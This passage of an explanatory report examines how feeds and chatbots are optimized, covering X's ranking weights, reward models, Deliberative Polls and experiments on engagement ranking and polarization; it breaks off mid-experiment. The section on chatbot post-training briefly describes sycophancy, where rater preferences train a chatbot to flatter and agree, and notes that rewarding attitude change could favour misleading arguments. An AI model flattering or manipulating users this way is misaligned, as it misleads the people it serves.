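# Optimizing Recommenders and Chatbots for Deliberation Instead of Engagement

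## What a ranking system or chatbot is optimized for

A recommender system is software that chooses which items a person sees, and in what order, from far more material than anyone could look at. Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, X and YouTube all rely on one. A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini writes its answers with a language model, an AI system that learns from text to write, converse and classify. Engineers set up both kinds of system to increase a measurable quantity, called the objective. For recommender systems, the objective is mostly engagement, meaning what users do with content, such as clicking, liking, replying, sharing and watching. For chatbots, it is partly the approval of people who read the answers.

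Some researchers and a few companies have proposed rewarding these systems instead for helping people deliberate, and in particular understand those they disagree with. Whether that can work depends a good deal on which part of the system uses this objective and who can change it.

### How a feed puts posts in order

Most large platforms follow the same steps to rank posts. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes LinkedIn's version. Software gathers candidate posts from several sources, and a model predicts how likely the member is to take each of several actions on each post. The actions include a "long dwell" (lingering on a post past a time threshold) and a like, comment or share. The predictions are then weighted and combined into one score per post, which determines the order of the feed. X draws its candidates from accounts the user follows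 and from a global pool. It narrows a few thousand candidates to about 35, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the code that X published in August 2026. X's model makes about sixty predictions for every post.

In Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, engineers at Meta write the score for Instagram's feed as

$$s(c) = \sum_j w_j \, p_j(c)$$

Here *c* is a candidate post, *p<sub>j</sub>(c)* is the predicted probability that this viewer will take action *j* on it (or, for viewing time, a predicted number of seconds), and *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight on that action. The working system is mainly this weighted sum, with some further multiplications.

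How a system ranks two posts can depend heavily on the weights it gives to likes, reposts and replies. In this example, one viewer could be shown either of two posts about a proposed cap on rents. Post A is a jab at landlords, and Post B explains how a similar cap worked out in another city. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are real ones from X. When X, then still Twitter, first published its weights in 2023, a like counted for half as much as a retweet and a reply for 27 times as much, as Messing reported in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* By August 2026, the weights were 0.5 for a like, about 1 for a repost and about 5 for a reply, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*.

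| | Like | Repost | Reply | Score with 2023 weights | Score with August 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 4% | 2% | 4% | 1.12 | 0.24 |
| Post B | 30% | 10% | 1% | 0.52 | 0.30 |

With the 2023 weights, post A scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.02 + 27 × 0.04 = 1.12 and ranks first. If the reply weight is cut from 27 to 5, post B overtakes it, even though the posts and the viewer's predicted behavior are the same in both columns.

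The example leaves out dozens of terms, so it does not show that X now favors explainers over jabs. One omitted term, for copying a post's link, had a weight of about 20 in the August list. The weights also don't directly measure how much the company values each action, because, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out, they compensate for rarity too. People reply much less often than they like, so a predicted reply needs a bigger multiplier to affect the score at all. The same adjustment applies to the negative weights, which are for actions that nobody wants to provoke. The report weight, −234, multiplies the chance that the particular viewer will report the post, and the formula contains no count of reports already made. One report therefore does not cancel 468 likes, as some claimed after the release because the report weight is 468 times the size of the like weight.

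Platforms also change the weights often. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that Twitter kept its formula in a separate file for this reason. Mick, a user who keeps a running log of X's releases, recorded in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that X changed the weight on a predicted "not interested" tap four times between August and December 2026, taking it from −43.2 to −55.72.

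So who chooses the weights, and to what end? At Instagram an automated search tunes them against a few company-wide measures. Chen and colleagues name sessions and daily active users as Meta's core measures of whether people visit and come back. Engagement in the formula is therefore a means to something else, which is why the word "objective" causes confusion. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a summary of a workshop with staff from seven platforms, separate four levels at which a company can be said to maximize something:

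- the topline goals of a team or the whole company, such as revenue or daily users
- the results a team must show over six to twelve months, against a group of users who never received its changes
- the measures that decide, after a test of a week or two, whether a feature launches
- the terms in the ranking formula

Even if a team adds a term for mutual understanding to the ranking formula, managers could still cancel the feature at launch because people opened the app less. Changing the ranking can reduce use. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment that gave some users a roughly chronological feed instead of the usual ranking. Over three months, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

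The predictions in the formula don't have to be about engagement. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already predicted how a user would answer a survey question such as "Is this post worth your time?" and ranked partly on that. Such answers are stated preferences, meaning what users say they want rather than what their clicks suggest. The predictions are rough. One platform put their typical correlation with real answers at about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect. Adding a term to the formula can be quick. Chen and colleagues write that at Instagram, a new term built from existing predictions ships in hours. The hard part of building a feed for deliberation is finding a proxy for deliberation that a model can predict one post at a time.

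### How ratings give a chatbot its objective

A chatbot writes answers instead of sorting posts, and it gets its objective through training. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which makes it fluent. A later stage, called post-training, does more to determine how it answers questions. In a common version, people read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. It gives each answer a number *r*, and the larger *r*(A) − *r*(B) is, the more likely a rater is to prefer A to B. Further training adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get higher values of *r*, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Developers also use thumbs-up clicks from users, ratings by other AI models that follow written principles, and automatic checks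 on mathematics and code. The reward model does roughly the same job as the weighted sum in a feed, but it contains no short list of weights that anyone can read and edit. To change the objective, a developer has to collect different ratings or give the raters different instructions. If raters tend to prefer answers that flatter them or agree with them, training will reward flattery and agreement, a fault that researchers call sycophancy.

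### What counts as deliberation

Deliberation means weighing reasons for and against a proposal, using balanced information and in discussion with people who disagree. Someone who reads only a tenants' union's leaflet on a rent cap isn't fully deliberating, because the leaflet presents one side's reasons. Nor is someone who reads a fair briefing alone, with no one there to object.

People often use the word "deliberation" for things that only tend to accompany it, such as civility, consensus, moderation and reduced hostility. Civility is a matter of tone. Two neighbors can discuss a rent cap politely without giving each other any reasons, while people at a bad-tempered meeting may give many. Consensus is one possible result of deliberation, but a group can also reach it because nobody felt like objecting, and a good discussion may end in a split vote with both sides clearer about where they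 disagree. Deliberation can also make someone's views less moderate, since a person hearing the arguments for the first time may find one side's much stronger. Reduced hostility is a change of feeling, and supporting the same football team can produce it even when people have no proposal to discuss.

Suppose Ruth lets out two flats, opposes the cap, and thinks its supporters want something for nothing. After an evening with a neutral briefing and a group of tenants, she can state their case in terms they accept as their own. They fear sudden increases more than high rents, because a forced move in the middle of a year means a new school for the children. She still opposes the cap, since she expects owners to sell instead of letting. She understands her opponents better, but when asked before and after the evening how far she supports the cap, from 0 to 10, she answers 2 both times.

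All four of the stand-ins are easier to measure than what happened to Ruth, which is a large part of why they get used.

### How researchers measure polarization

One common measure is affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A voter who rates their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55. That gap can shrink to 45 in two ways that mean quite different things. The voter could warm to the other party and rate it 35, or sour on their own party and rate it 70.

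Issue polarization is the distance between groups' positions on a policy question. If tenants average 8 on the scale of support for the rent cap and landlords average 3, the distance is 5. Issue polarization and dislike between groups can change independently, because people can dislike each other intensely while disagreeing about little.

Neither would detect the change in Ruth, because her position stayed at 2 and she may like tenants' campaigners no better than before. To detect an improvement like hers, a researcher has to test understanding directly, for example by asking each side to estimate the other's answers and comparing those estimates with the actual answers.

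Studies use different scales, so researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SD). The SD measures how spread out a set of answers is. When answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within one SD of the average. If thermometer ratings of the other party have an SD of 25 degrees, a treatment that raises the average rating by 2.5 degrees has an effect of 0.1 SD. An effect of that size would move a person from being warmer than 50% of untreated people to being warmer than 54%.

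### Four things an objective could reward

An objective meant to serve deliberation has to reward something a machine can score, and the proposals fall into four kinds.

The simplest objective rewards attributes of the content. A classifier gives each post a score that is the same for every user. Platforms already do this for spam, toxicity and informativeness. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) goes further by using a language model to label the values each post expresses, then reordering the feed by the values a user has chosen to see more of. The resulting order was uncorrelated with the order of the users' engagement feeds, so this kind of objective can change a feed a great deal. For deliberation, the attributes might be whether a post gives a reason or describes the opposing view accurately. A platform can add these scores directly to the weighted sum. But a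 well-reasoned post may have no effect on its readers, and people who want reach will learn to write posts that the classifier scores highly.

Another option is to reward posts that opposed groups both approve of, an approach called bridging. If the groups are equal in size, a post approved by 90% of one and 10% of the other has the same average approval as a post approved by half of each, but a bridging objective ranks the second post higher. The best-known example is Community Notes, X's system for adding user-written context to posts. The term also covers rewarding content because it helps opponents understand each other. Some evidence suggests that cross-group approval tracks quality. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 internal Facebook study, which found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be much better than comments with a uniform one, with more helpful and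 respectful language. But both sides also approve of posts unrelated to their disagreement, such as pictures of puppies. And an honest statement of the landlords' case, which tenants might learn the most from, could easily fail to win their approval.

A developer could reward a system directly for changing users' attitudes, for example when a user's thermometer rating of the other side goes up. This is hard to do in a feed, because the user has seen thousands of posts and no one can tell which of them caused the change. Cunningham and colleagues also report that changes to ranking seldom shift attitudes such as polarization by enough to show up in a typical experiment. Chatbots are easier, since a developer can ask the same question just before and just after a ten-minute conversation. The danger is that training on the rating rewards a misleading argument as much as a sound one if both raise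 it by five degrees.

The remaining option is to reward the quality of the discussion, measured by whether people gave reasons, replied to what the others had said, and heard the best case against their own view. This measure scores an exchange between people and comes closest to the definition of deliberation. Ruth's evening would score well even though her vote stayed the same. But the measure needs a discussion to score, and people scrolling through a feed mostly read alone. It also needs a standard of good argument for human coders or a language model to apply. If that standard gives points for citing evidence, a tenant who describes what happened to her own family when the rent went up will score below a landlord who cites figures from a spreadsheet.

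## Deliberative Polling: opinions before and after organized discussion

Ruth's evening with a neutral briefing and a group of tenants was a small version of a Deliberative Poll. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had time to study it and discuss it with opponents. It records participants' opinions before and after a long discussion to measure how the discussion changed them, whereas an ordinary poll records opinions that people may have formed in seconds. The changes are often large, which makes the method an attractive standard for a feed or chatbot meant to encourage deliberation, but whether software can reproduce them depends on what caused them.

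### The procedure

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe a full poll, which runs as follows:

1. Researchers recruit a random sample of the public, stratified so that it resembles the population.
2. The participants answer a survey before they see any material.
3. They receive a briefing that gives the arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee with differing views has checked it for balance and accuracy.
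4. Organizers assign them at random to small groups. A moderator takes each group through the arguments without hinting at a view.
5. Each group agrees on questions and puts them to a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
6. The participants answer the same survey again, in confidence.
7. A control group answers both surveys but gets no briefing and no discussion.

People change their answers between surveys for reasons unrelated to the event, such as news or second thoughts, so researchers use a control group to measure that change. If support for a rent cap rises by 1.5 points among participants and by 0.5 among controls, researchers attribute 1 point to the event. The discussion groups never vote on the proposals or try to reach a common position, so participants don't have to agree with one another.

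The discussion seems to be essential. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier polls in which people who received the information without the discussion changed their opinions little or not at all.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, 523 registered voters completed America in One Room, a Deliberative Poll held over a long weekend in Dallas. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, recruited them and 844 controls. The participants met in small groups that averaged 13 people and stayed together all weekend. They discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Each person rated every proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor).

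Fishkin and colleagues concentrated on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most. To qualify, a proposal had to have most Democrats with an opinion on one side and most Republicans on the other, with at least 15% of each party at its own extreme, 0 or 10. After the weekend the parties' averages were closer on 22 of the 26. On 20, the researchers found significant depolarization compared with the control group. Four of the larger shifts, in average ratings, were these:

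| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |

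In every row, both parties moved in the same direction, and the gap shrank because one moved further. Democrats became less supportive of the two economic proposals after hearing about the national debt and about areas where a $15 wage would be high. A few other gaps didn't shrink. The gap on the Green New Deal, a plan for major investment in infrastructure and renewable energy, grew from 4.59 to 4.98.

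Participants also felt warmer toward the other party. On the feeling thermometer, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from about 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings barely changed. Both parties rated their own side much as before, so the fall in affective polarization came from higher ratings of the other party. The new ratings are still low, but a gain of 13 or 14 degrees is large for this kind of research.

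People with the most extreme policy views warmed the most. Republicans who had given extreme answers to at least 16 of the 26 questions went from 5 degrees to 29. But there were only ten of them, and a rating that starts at 5 has little room to fall.

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed participants and controls again ten months later, during the presidential campaign, and found that the policy changes had mostly faded. Participants had drifted back toward their old positions, and there appeared to be no long-term effect on their policy views compared with the controls. Fishkin and colleagues reply that a public consultation needs only the considered opinions people hold at the end of the weekend. That is reasonable for a consultation, but less so for a feed meant to leave people understanding each other better.

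Other differences between participants and controls lasted. Participants followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to and to know which party controlled each house of Congress. In October 2020, a year after the weekend, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among participants and by 3.8 points among controls.

That last difference is surprisingly large, and the study only partly explains it. The researchers ruled out differential dropout between the two groups, and found that the groups had started with similar views of people who disagreed with them. They then estimated how much of the effect on voting came from the policy shifts over the weekend. Those shifts raised the probability of intending to vote for Biden by about 2 percentage points overall, and by about 6 among people who had started slightly left of center.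 Most of the 24-point difference between the groups' margins must therefore have other causes. The estimates assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the policy shifts and the vote, which random sampling can't guarantee.

### A climate poll moderated by software

Flying hundreds of people to a hotel is expensive, so researchers at Stanford built an online platform that runs the small groups by video without a human moderator. Its largest early test was a 2021 poll on climate and energy, with 962 participants in 104 groups. According to *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, a report on the results by members of the same team, the software keeps a queue of speakers and gives each one 45 seconds. It also nudges people who have been quiet, intervenes when someone is uncivil, and takes the group through an agenda of proposals with initial arguments for and against each.

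Members vote on whether they have discussed a proposal enough and covered both sides, and the platform moves on when they think so. They also write and choose their own questions for the experts. The team calls the platform "AI-assisted" because it leaves these judgments to the group. Participants rated it at least as highly as participants in other polls rated human moderators.

Between early August and late September, participants' answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 policy questions. The researchers also compared participants with 661 controls on the 27 questions that most divided the parties, and found significant differences on 22. NORC drew the participants and controls as separate samples from one national panel and weighted them to be comparable. This design provides weaker evidence than randomly dividing one set of volunteers, because people who agree to a long discussion of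 climate policy may be readier to change their minds.

Almost all the changes in opinion were toward doing more about climate change. Republican support for many proposals rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Democrats became more favorable to new nuclear power plants. Most Republicans stayed wary of a 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and gas. Participants also grew more worried about the environment and agreed more with four statements about climate change. This agreement rose most among the most conservative participants.

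A year later, just before the 2022 midterm elections, the researchers asked which party people wanted to control Congress. Participation had no strong effect on the answer by itself, but it strengthened the connection between the answer and how much climate mattered to the person. Among people who rated climate as most important, participants and controls differed by 10% in their likelihood of supporting Democratic control. Participants who gave climate no weight were 23% less likely to support it than similar controls. Participation did not strengthen the connection for crime, which the groups hadn't discussed.

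The researchers take this as evidence that deliberation helps people vote on the issues. But people rated climate's importance after the poll, and the poll may have changed who rated it highly. So the participants who called climate important may have differed from the controls who did in ways that also affect how people vote.

A Finnish experiment offers a cleaner comparison of moderators. According to Sitra's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament*, organizers randomly assigned people to software-moderated groups online, human-moderated groups online, or human-moderated groups in person. In all three, opinions moved toward a more liberal drug policy and away from cheaper motor fuel. Software can apparently run the meeting about as well as a person can. But participants still supplied the arguments, so the result is weak evidence about chatbots that supply arguments themselves.

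### Later polls, and a different measure of change

Meta has used the Stanford platform for two international polls, one in 2022 on the metaverse, with participants from 32 countries, and one in 2023 on generative AI. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) used both polls in *Beyond Polarization* to study whether people rethink their positions or their opinions just converge.

Suppose three people rate a rent cap 2, 5 and 8. After a discussion they rate it 4, 5 and 6. Disagreement has fallen, but the order is the same, as it would be if everyone had simply edged toward the middle. If they had ended at 5, 4 and 6 instead, disagreement would have fallen by exactly as much, but the first two people would have swapped places. Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, captures the difference. With no tied ratings, it is

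$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in reversed order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

In the first case τ is 3/3, or 1. In the second it is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

Participants had a lower τ than controls on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023, so discussion reshuffled opinions more than answering a survey twice did. The controls' answers consistently converged between surveys, while the participants' answers converged on some questions and spread out on others. A low τ is only indirect evidence that participants rethought their views, since confusion would also lower it. Still, these results are a reason not to treat agreement as the sign that deliberation has worked.

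The most recent polls include two on AI itself. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covers an October 2025 poll on Colorado's law about software that makes decisions in areas such as housing and health care. The poll had 202 participants and 273 controls from across the United States, plus 52 participants and 67 controls from Colorado. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India used the Stanford platform to discuss AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf). The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. The lab's announcement gives no before-and-after figures for these views, so it doesn't show how much discussion changed them.

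### When one side does most of the moving

In the climate poll, Republicans moved a long way toward Democrats, who mostly didn't move toward them. It is unclear whether this shift was depolarization or one side winning the argument.

Fishkin and colleagues define one-sided depolarization as a case where one party's average moves toward or past the midpoint while the other party's does not move significantly toward it. They also count cases where both parties end up on the same side of a proposal, even if the distance between them has grown. They expected movement because many partisans had formed their views without seriously considering the other side's case, and they expected a party that had heard less of the relevant evidence to move further. They point out that the direction varies by subject. In 2019, participants moved left on four of the five issue areas and right on the economy.

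The definition is a fair description of distance, but it doesn't distinguish learning from persuasion. A one-sided advertising campaign that worked only on Republicans would also satisfy it. The climate beliefs don't settle whether participants learned or were persuaded. One of the four statements was that failing to act would threaten human life on earth within a century. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* treats this as factual, but it is a contestable prediction, and greater agreement with it isn't clearly a gain in knowledge.

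*Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a later poll of 175 voters who met in Philadelphia. Support for more visas for low-skilled workers rose from 41% to 69% among Democrats and from 9% to 30% among Republicans. The lab lists this among the findings of an event that reduced polarization, but the gap between the parties on this question grew from 32 points to 39. Both parties may have had good reasons to move, but a system optimized to narrow the gap would have scored the discussion as a failure.

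The reason to trust the climate result is that people heard both sides and questioned experts who disagreed. Training an AI system only to reproduce the result would not reward it for keeping this procedure.

### Who frames the discussion and who gets heard

That case depends on a balanced briefing. Whoever writes it chooses the proposals, arguments and facts, and a slanted selection could change the opinions of a thousand people even if every meeting ran perfectly. Fishkin and colleagues answer that people with opposing views check the material, that groups can raise their own arguments, and that in 2019 groups could also send questions to neutral fact-checkers. More than 90% of the 2019 participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

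These safeguards make crude bias unlikely, but the organizers still set the agenda. The November 2025 forum had Meta, Microsoft and four other companies as partners, and its briefing, which outside groups checked, covered products that such companies sell. Participants can't easily notice that a proposal is missing from the list. A stronger test would be to have rival teams write separate briefings, assign the briefings to groups at random, and see whether the groups reached different views.

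Another worry is that discussion makes people more extreme. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this the law of group polarization. When like-minded people talk, most of the arguments they hear favor the side they already lean toward, and each person also feels pressure to keep up with the others. Ten landlords who mildly oppose a rent cap may firmly oppose it after talking to each other. A Deliberative Poll works against one-sided arguments with a balanced briefing and random groups, and against social pressure with confidential surveys.

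Its results suggest that the remedy works in these conditions. They don't refute Sunstein's claim, which is about like-minded groups. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of 80 papers on deliberation and polarization, in which about as many studies found an increase in polarization as found a decrease. So "get people talking" is poor advice for a platform, because a feed that starts lively discussions among people who already agree could easily increase polarization.

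The political scientist Lynn Sanders and the philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that deliberation favors people who are used to speaking in public and whose calm, orderly style others take for good reasoning. Those people tend to be better educated and better off, and the rest get less of a hearing even when nobody means to exclude them. Sanders wanted more room for people's testimony about their own experience, and Young wanted more room for storytelling and other kinds of speech besides formal argument.

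The speaking queue and the nudges stop confident people from taking all the time, but equal time doesn't guarantee equal influence. Goyal and colleagues used a language model to code 6,232 statements from 116 groups in a 2021 poll at American colleges. Groups moved toward the positions that members had supported in discussion, and the link was stronger where members gave better justifications, but not where they offered new information. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if people who are good at giving reasons have more influence. However, the coding counted examples and anecdotes as justification, so a tenant describing her own eviction could score well.

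The 2019 follow-up provides a further reply. Fishkin and colleagues found that the lasting effects on voting were concentrated among people without a college degree, and that political engagement grew most among those who had known least about politics. The method evidently doesn't leave these people behind. But Sanders and Young could answer that those who changed most may have been persuaded by more articulate participants. To settle the question, researchers would need to know whose arguments persuaded whom.

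### What a feed or a private chat lacks

Unlike a chatbot, a feed includes real people who disagree with the user. But the user hasn't agreed to discuss anything with them, and no one ensures that each side gets a turn or sees the same briefing. The people who see a post are also far from a random sample. A ranking system could change some of this by showing more posts from the other side, but that would be closer to supplying information than to organizing a discussion, and information alone had very little effect in the earlier polls.

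A chatbot could do more of the moderator's work. It can write a balanced briefing, bring up an argument the user has skipped, and answer questions at any hour. In a private chat, however, it takes the place of the briefing, the opponents, the moderator and the expert panel, so nobody else is present to notice if it has a slant.

Both also lack the conditions that the researchers think produced the effects. Fishkin and colleagues draw on the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who found that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify their judgments or think the judgments will matter. Participants in a group of 13 have to explain themselves to one another, unlike someone scrolling alone. To explain the warmer feelings, the researchers cite work showing that contact between hostile groups tends to reduce prejudice when people meet as equals and cooperate on a shared task with an institution's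 support. In Dallas the task was writing questions for the experts. A Republican may learn the Democrats' best arguments from a chatbot, but without meeting or working with any Democrats.

None of these polls shows how much each element contributed, so a chatbot might work without some of them. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* proposes to judge a chatbot by whether its influence on users' views resembles that of a Deliberative Poll on the same topic. A match would show that the chatbot can move opinions in the same direction, but it could do so without users ever having to answer an opponent.

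## Engagement ranking on Twitter/X

A feed's ranking determines which political opponents a user hears from and in what tone. The feed provides no moderator or balanced briefing. Critics of engagement ranking argue that it selects angrier and more hostile posts than people would otherwise see, and that reading them makes people dislike the other side more. Research on Twitter (renamed X in July 2023) provides good evidence that the ranking selects such posts. The evidence that these posts change people's feelings is weaker, and several large experiments found no change.

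### What engagement ranking adds to a feed

People choose whom to follow, so an angry feed may only reflect a preference for angry accounts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) controls for this by comparing two feeds for the same person. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. The users then rated all the tweets, shuffled together, for the author's emotions, their own reactions, and whether they wanted to see more like them. The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses and analysis.

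The engagement ranking chose tweets that expressed more anger than those in users' chronological timelines, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD). The SD measures the spread among the chronological timelines. If those follow a bell curve, the average engagement timeline is angrier than about 68% of them. Among political tweets alone, the difference was 0.75 SD. The engagement timelines were also more partisan and contained more attacks on the tweet author's political opponents, by 0.24 SD each. The pattern was similar when GPT-4, rather than the users, rated the tweets.

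Users said that the tweets in the engagement timeline made them feel worse about the other side (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08 SD). They answered about each tweet right after reading it, so their answers don't show that anyone's general opinion of the other party changed. In the study's preprint, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) explain that they counted a tweet as zero for partisanship, hostility and feelings about either side if the user didn't consider it political. A timeline could therefore score higher just by containing more political tweets. This doesn't affect the anger result for political tweets.

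Across all tweets, users slightly preferred the engagement timeline to the chronological one, by 0.06 SD. But they rated the political tweets in the engagement timeline 0.18 SD lower than those in the chronological one. Twitter's own tests had found that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the site, so it seems to hold their attention partly with political tweets they would rather not see.

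Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggest how this could happen. They collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and used a language model to label the values each post expressed, from a standard list of 19 that includes caring, tradition and societal security. They then measured the correlation between each user's own ranking of the values and the order in which X's ranking promoted them, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

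Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that X's ranking promoted among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with people's own values. This mismatch was mostly among Democrats, whose correlation was −0.23, compared with −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, the correlation was similar for Democrats and very small but positive for Republicans.

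Replies may be responsible. Users liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and those Democrats replied to leaned slightly the other way. People reply to things they object to. The weights Twitter published the year before gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so arguing with opponents would have led the system to show a user more posts to argue with. X has since cut the reply weight, which should weaken any such feedback loop.

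Epstein and colleagues present the loop as a theory that still needs a causal test. Their data on how individuals engaged with posts cover 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and only 6.8% of the engagement was replies. The study didn't measure whether political attitudes changed.

### Ranking by what users say they want

If engagement poorly reflects what people want, a platform could ask them. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the ratings they already had. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, then made a new timeline from the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. Its tweets expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than those in the engagement timeline, and were less partisan and hostile.

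Almost all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The new timeline also did not differ significantly from the engagement timeline in how its tweets made readers feel about either side.

Ruth, the landlord who opposes the rent cap, would probably say no to a campaigner who calls landlords parasites. She might well also say no to a polite tenant and yes to a fellow landlord's joke about tenants. A feed built on her answers would be more pleasant for her, but she would learn less from it about why tenants want the cap.

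The simulation may exaggerate this increase in like-minded content. It had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, and engagement ranking had picked half of them, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to promote. The increase was also avoidable. Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores, and the original simulation broke ties at random. When the researchers broke them in favor of tweets without hostility, the timeline contained far fewer attacks and no more like-minded content than the engagement or chronological timelines.

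In another respect the simulation is too favorable, because it used people's real answers. A platform would have to predict those answers, and its predictions would be rough. Whether users' stated preferences should decide the ranking at all is a separate question about who has the authority to choose.

### Scoring posts for hostility

A platform could also score posts for hostility directly, without asking users what they want. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, worked out a method for this. They start with a concept that social scientists already know how to measure, turn its definition into instructions for rating posts, and have a language model apply the instructions at scale. They call the result a societal objective function. Their example was a measure of antidemocratic attitudes from an earlier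 study of 32,059 people, which has eight parts:

- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election
- support for violence against the other party's supporters
- support for candidates who behave undemocratically
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- unwillingness to have contact with the other party's supporters
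- doubting facts that favor the other party

Two researchers first rated by hand how much each of 405 political Facebook posts would promote that attitude in a reader, scoring each part from 1 to 3. The team then asked 1,380 Democrats and Republicans to read 60 of the posts in a mock feed and rate the other party on a feeling thermometer. The team randomly assigned how the feed was arranged. The table gives the difference in animosity, in degrees, compared with a feed that ranked posts by likes, comments and shares.

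| What participants saw | Difference in animosity |
|---|---|
| Most antidemocratic posts placed last | −5.0 |
| Antidemocratic posts replaced with prodemocratic ones | −4.5 |
| Antidemocratic posts blurred behind a warning | −3.2 (not significant) |
| A balance of left and right | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Chronological order | −4.8 |
| No feed | −8.1 |

People who read nothing were the least hostile, so the better feeds seem to have avoided some of the harm done by the engagement feed without making anyone friendlier than if they had read nothing. Balancing left and right hardly helped, which suggests that adding posts from the other side may not be enough to fix a feed. Chronological order did about as well as ranking by the antidemocratic score. None of the feeds changed participants' own support for undemocratic practices.

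The researchers then gave the rating instructions to GPT-4. On 200 posts it hadn't been tuned on, its total scores correlated at 0.75 with the human ones, and a feed ranked by its scores reduced animosity by about as much as the hand-rated feed had. On the individual ratings that make up the total, GPT-4 agreed closely with the human raters about dislike of the other party, but no better than chance about support for undemocratic practices.

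The instructions also penalize posts that contain "emotion or exaggeration," giving them a 2 for partisan animosity and another 2 for undemocratic practices, even if they endorse no such practices. A tenant's furious account of her eviction would therefore rank below a calm one. Sanders and Young objected to the same bias toward orderly speech in deliberation.

### Moving hostile posts up or down on X

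Reading a mock feed for seven minutes is very different from ordinary use. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on people's own X feeds in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, published in *Science* in 2025. They ran a field experiment, a randomized test on people using the real product, without needing X's cooperation.

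Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the "For You" feed as it loaded and sent it to the researchers' server. There, a language model checked each political post for the same eight attitudes and gave it one point for each one it expressed. The researchers treated a post with four or more points as hostile. For some participants, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. For others, it added hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds and matched to the user's political side. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds the extension left in their original order.

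The researchers recruited participants in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign, and 1,256 people finished the experiment. It began with three days of normal use, followed by seven days of changed feeds. Hostile posts made up about 11% of what participants saw at the start. The downranking cut exposure to them by 91%, and the insertions raised it by 23%.

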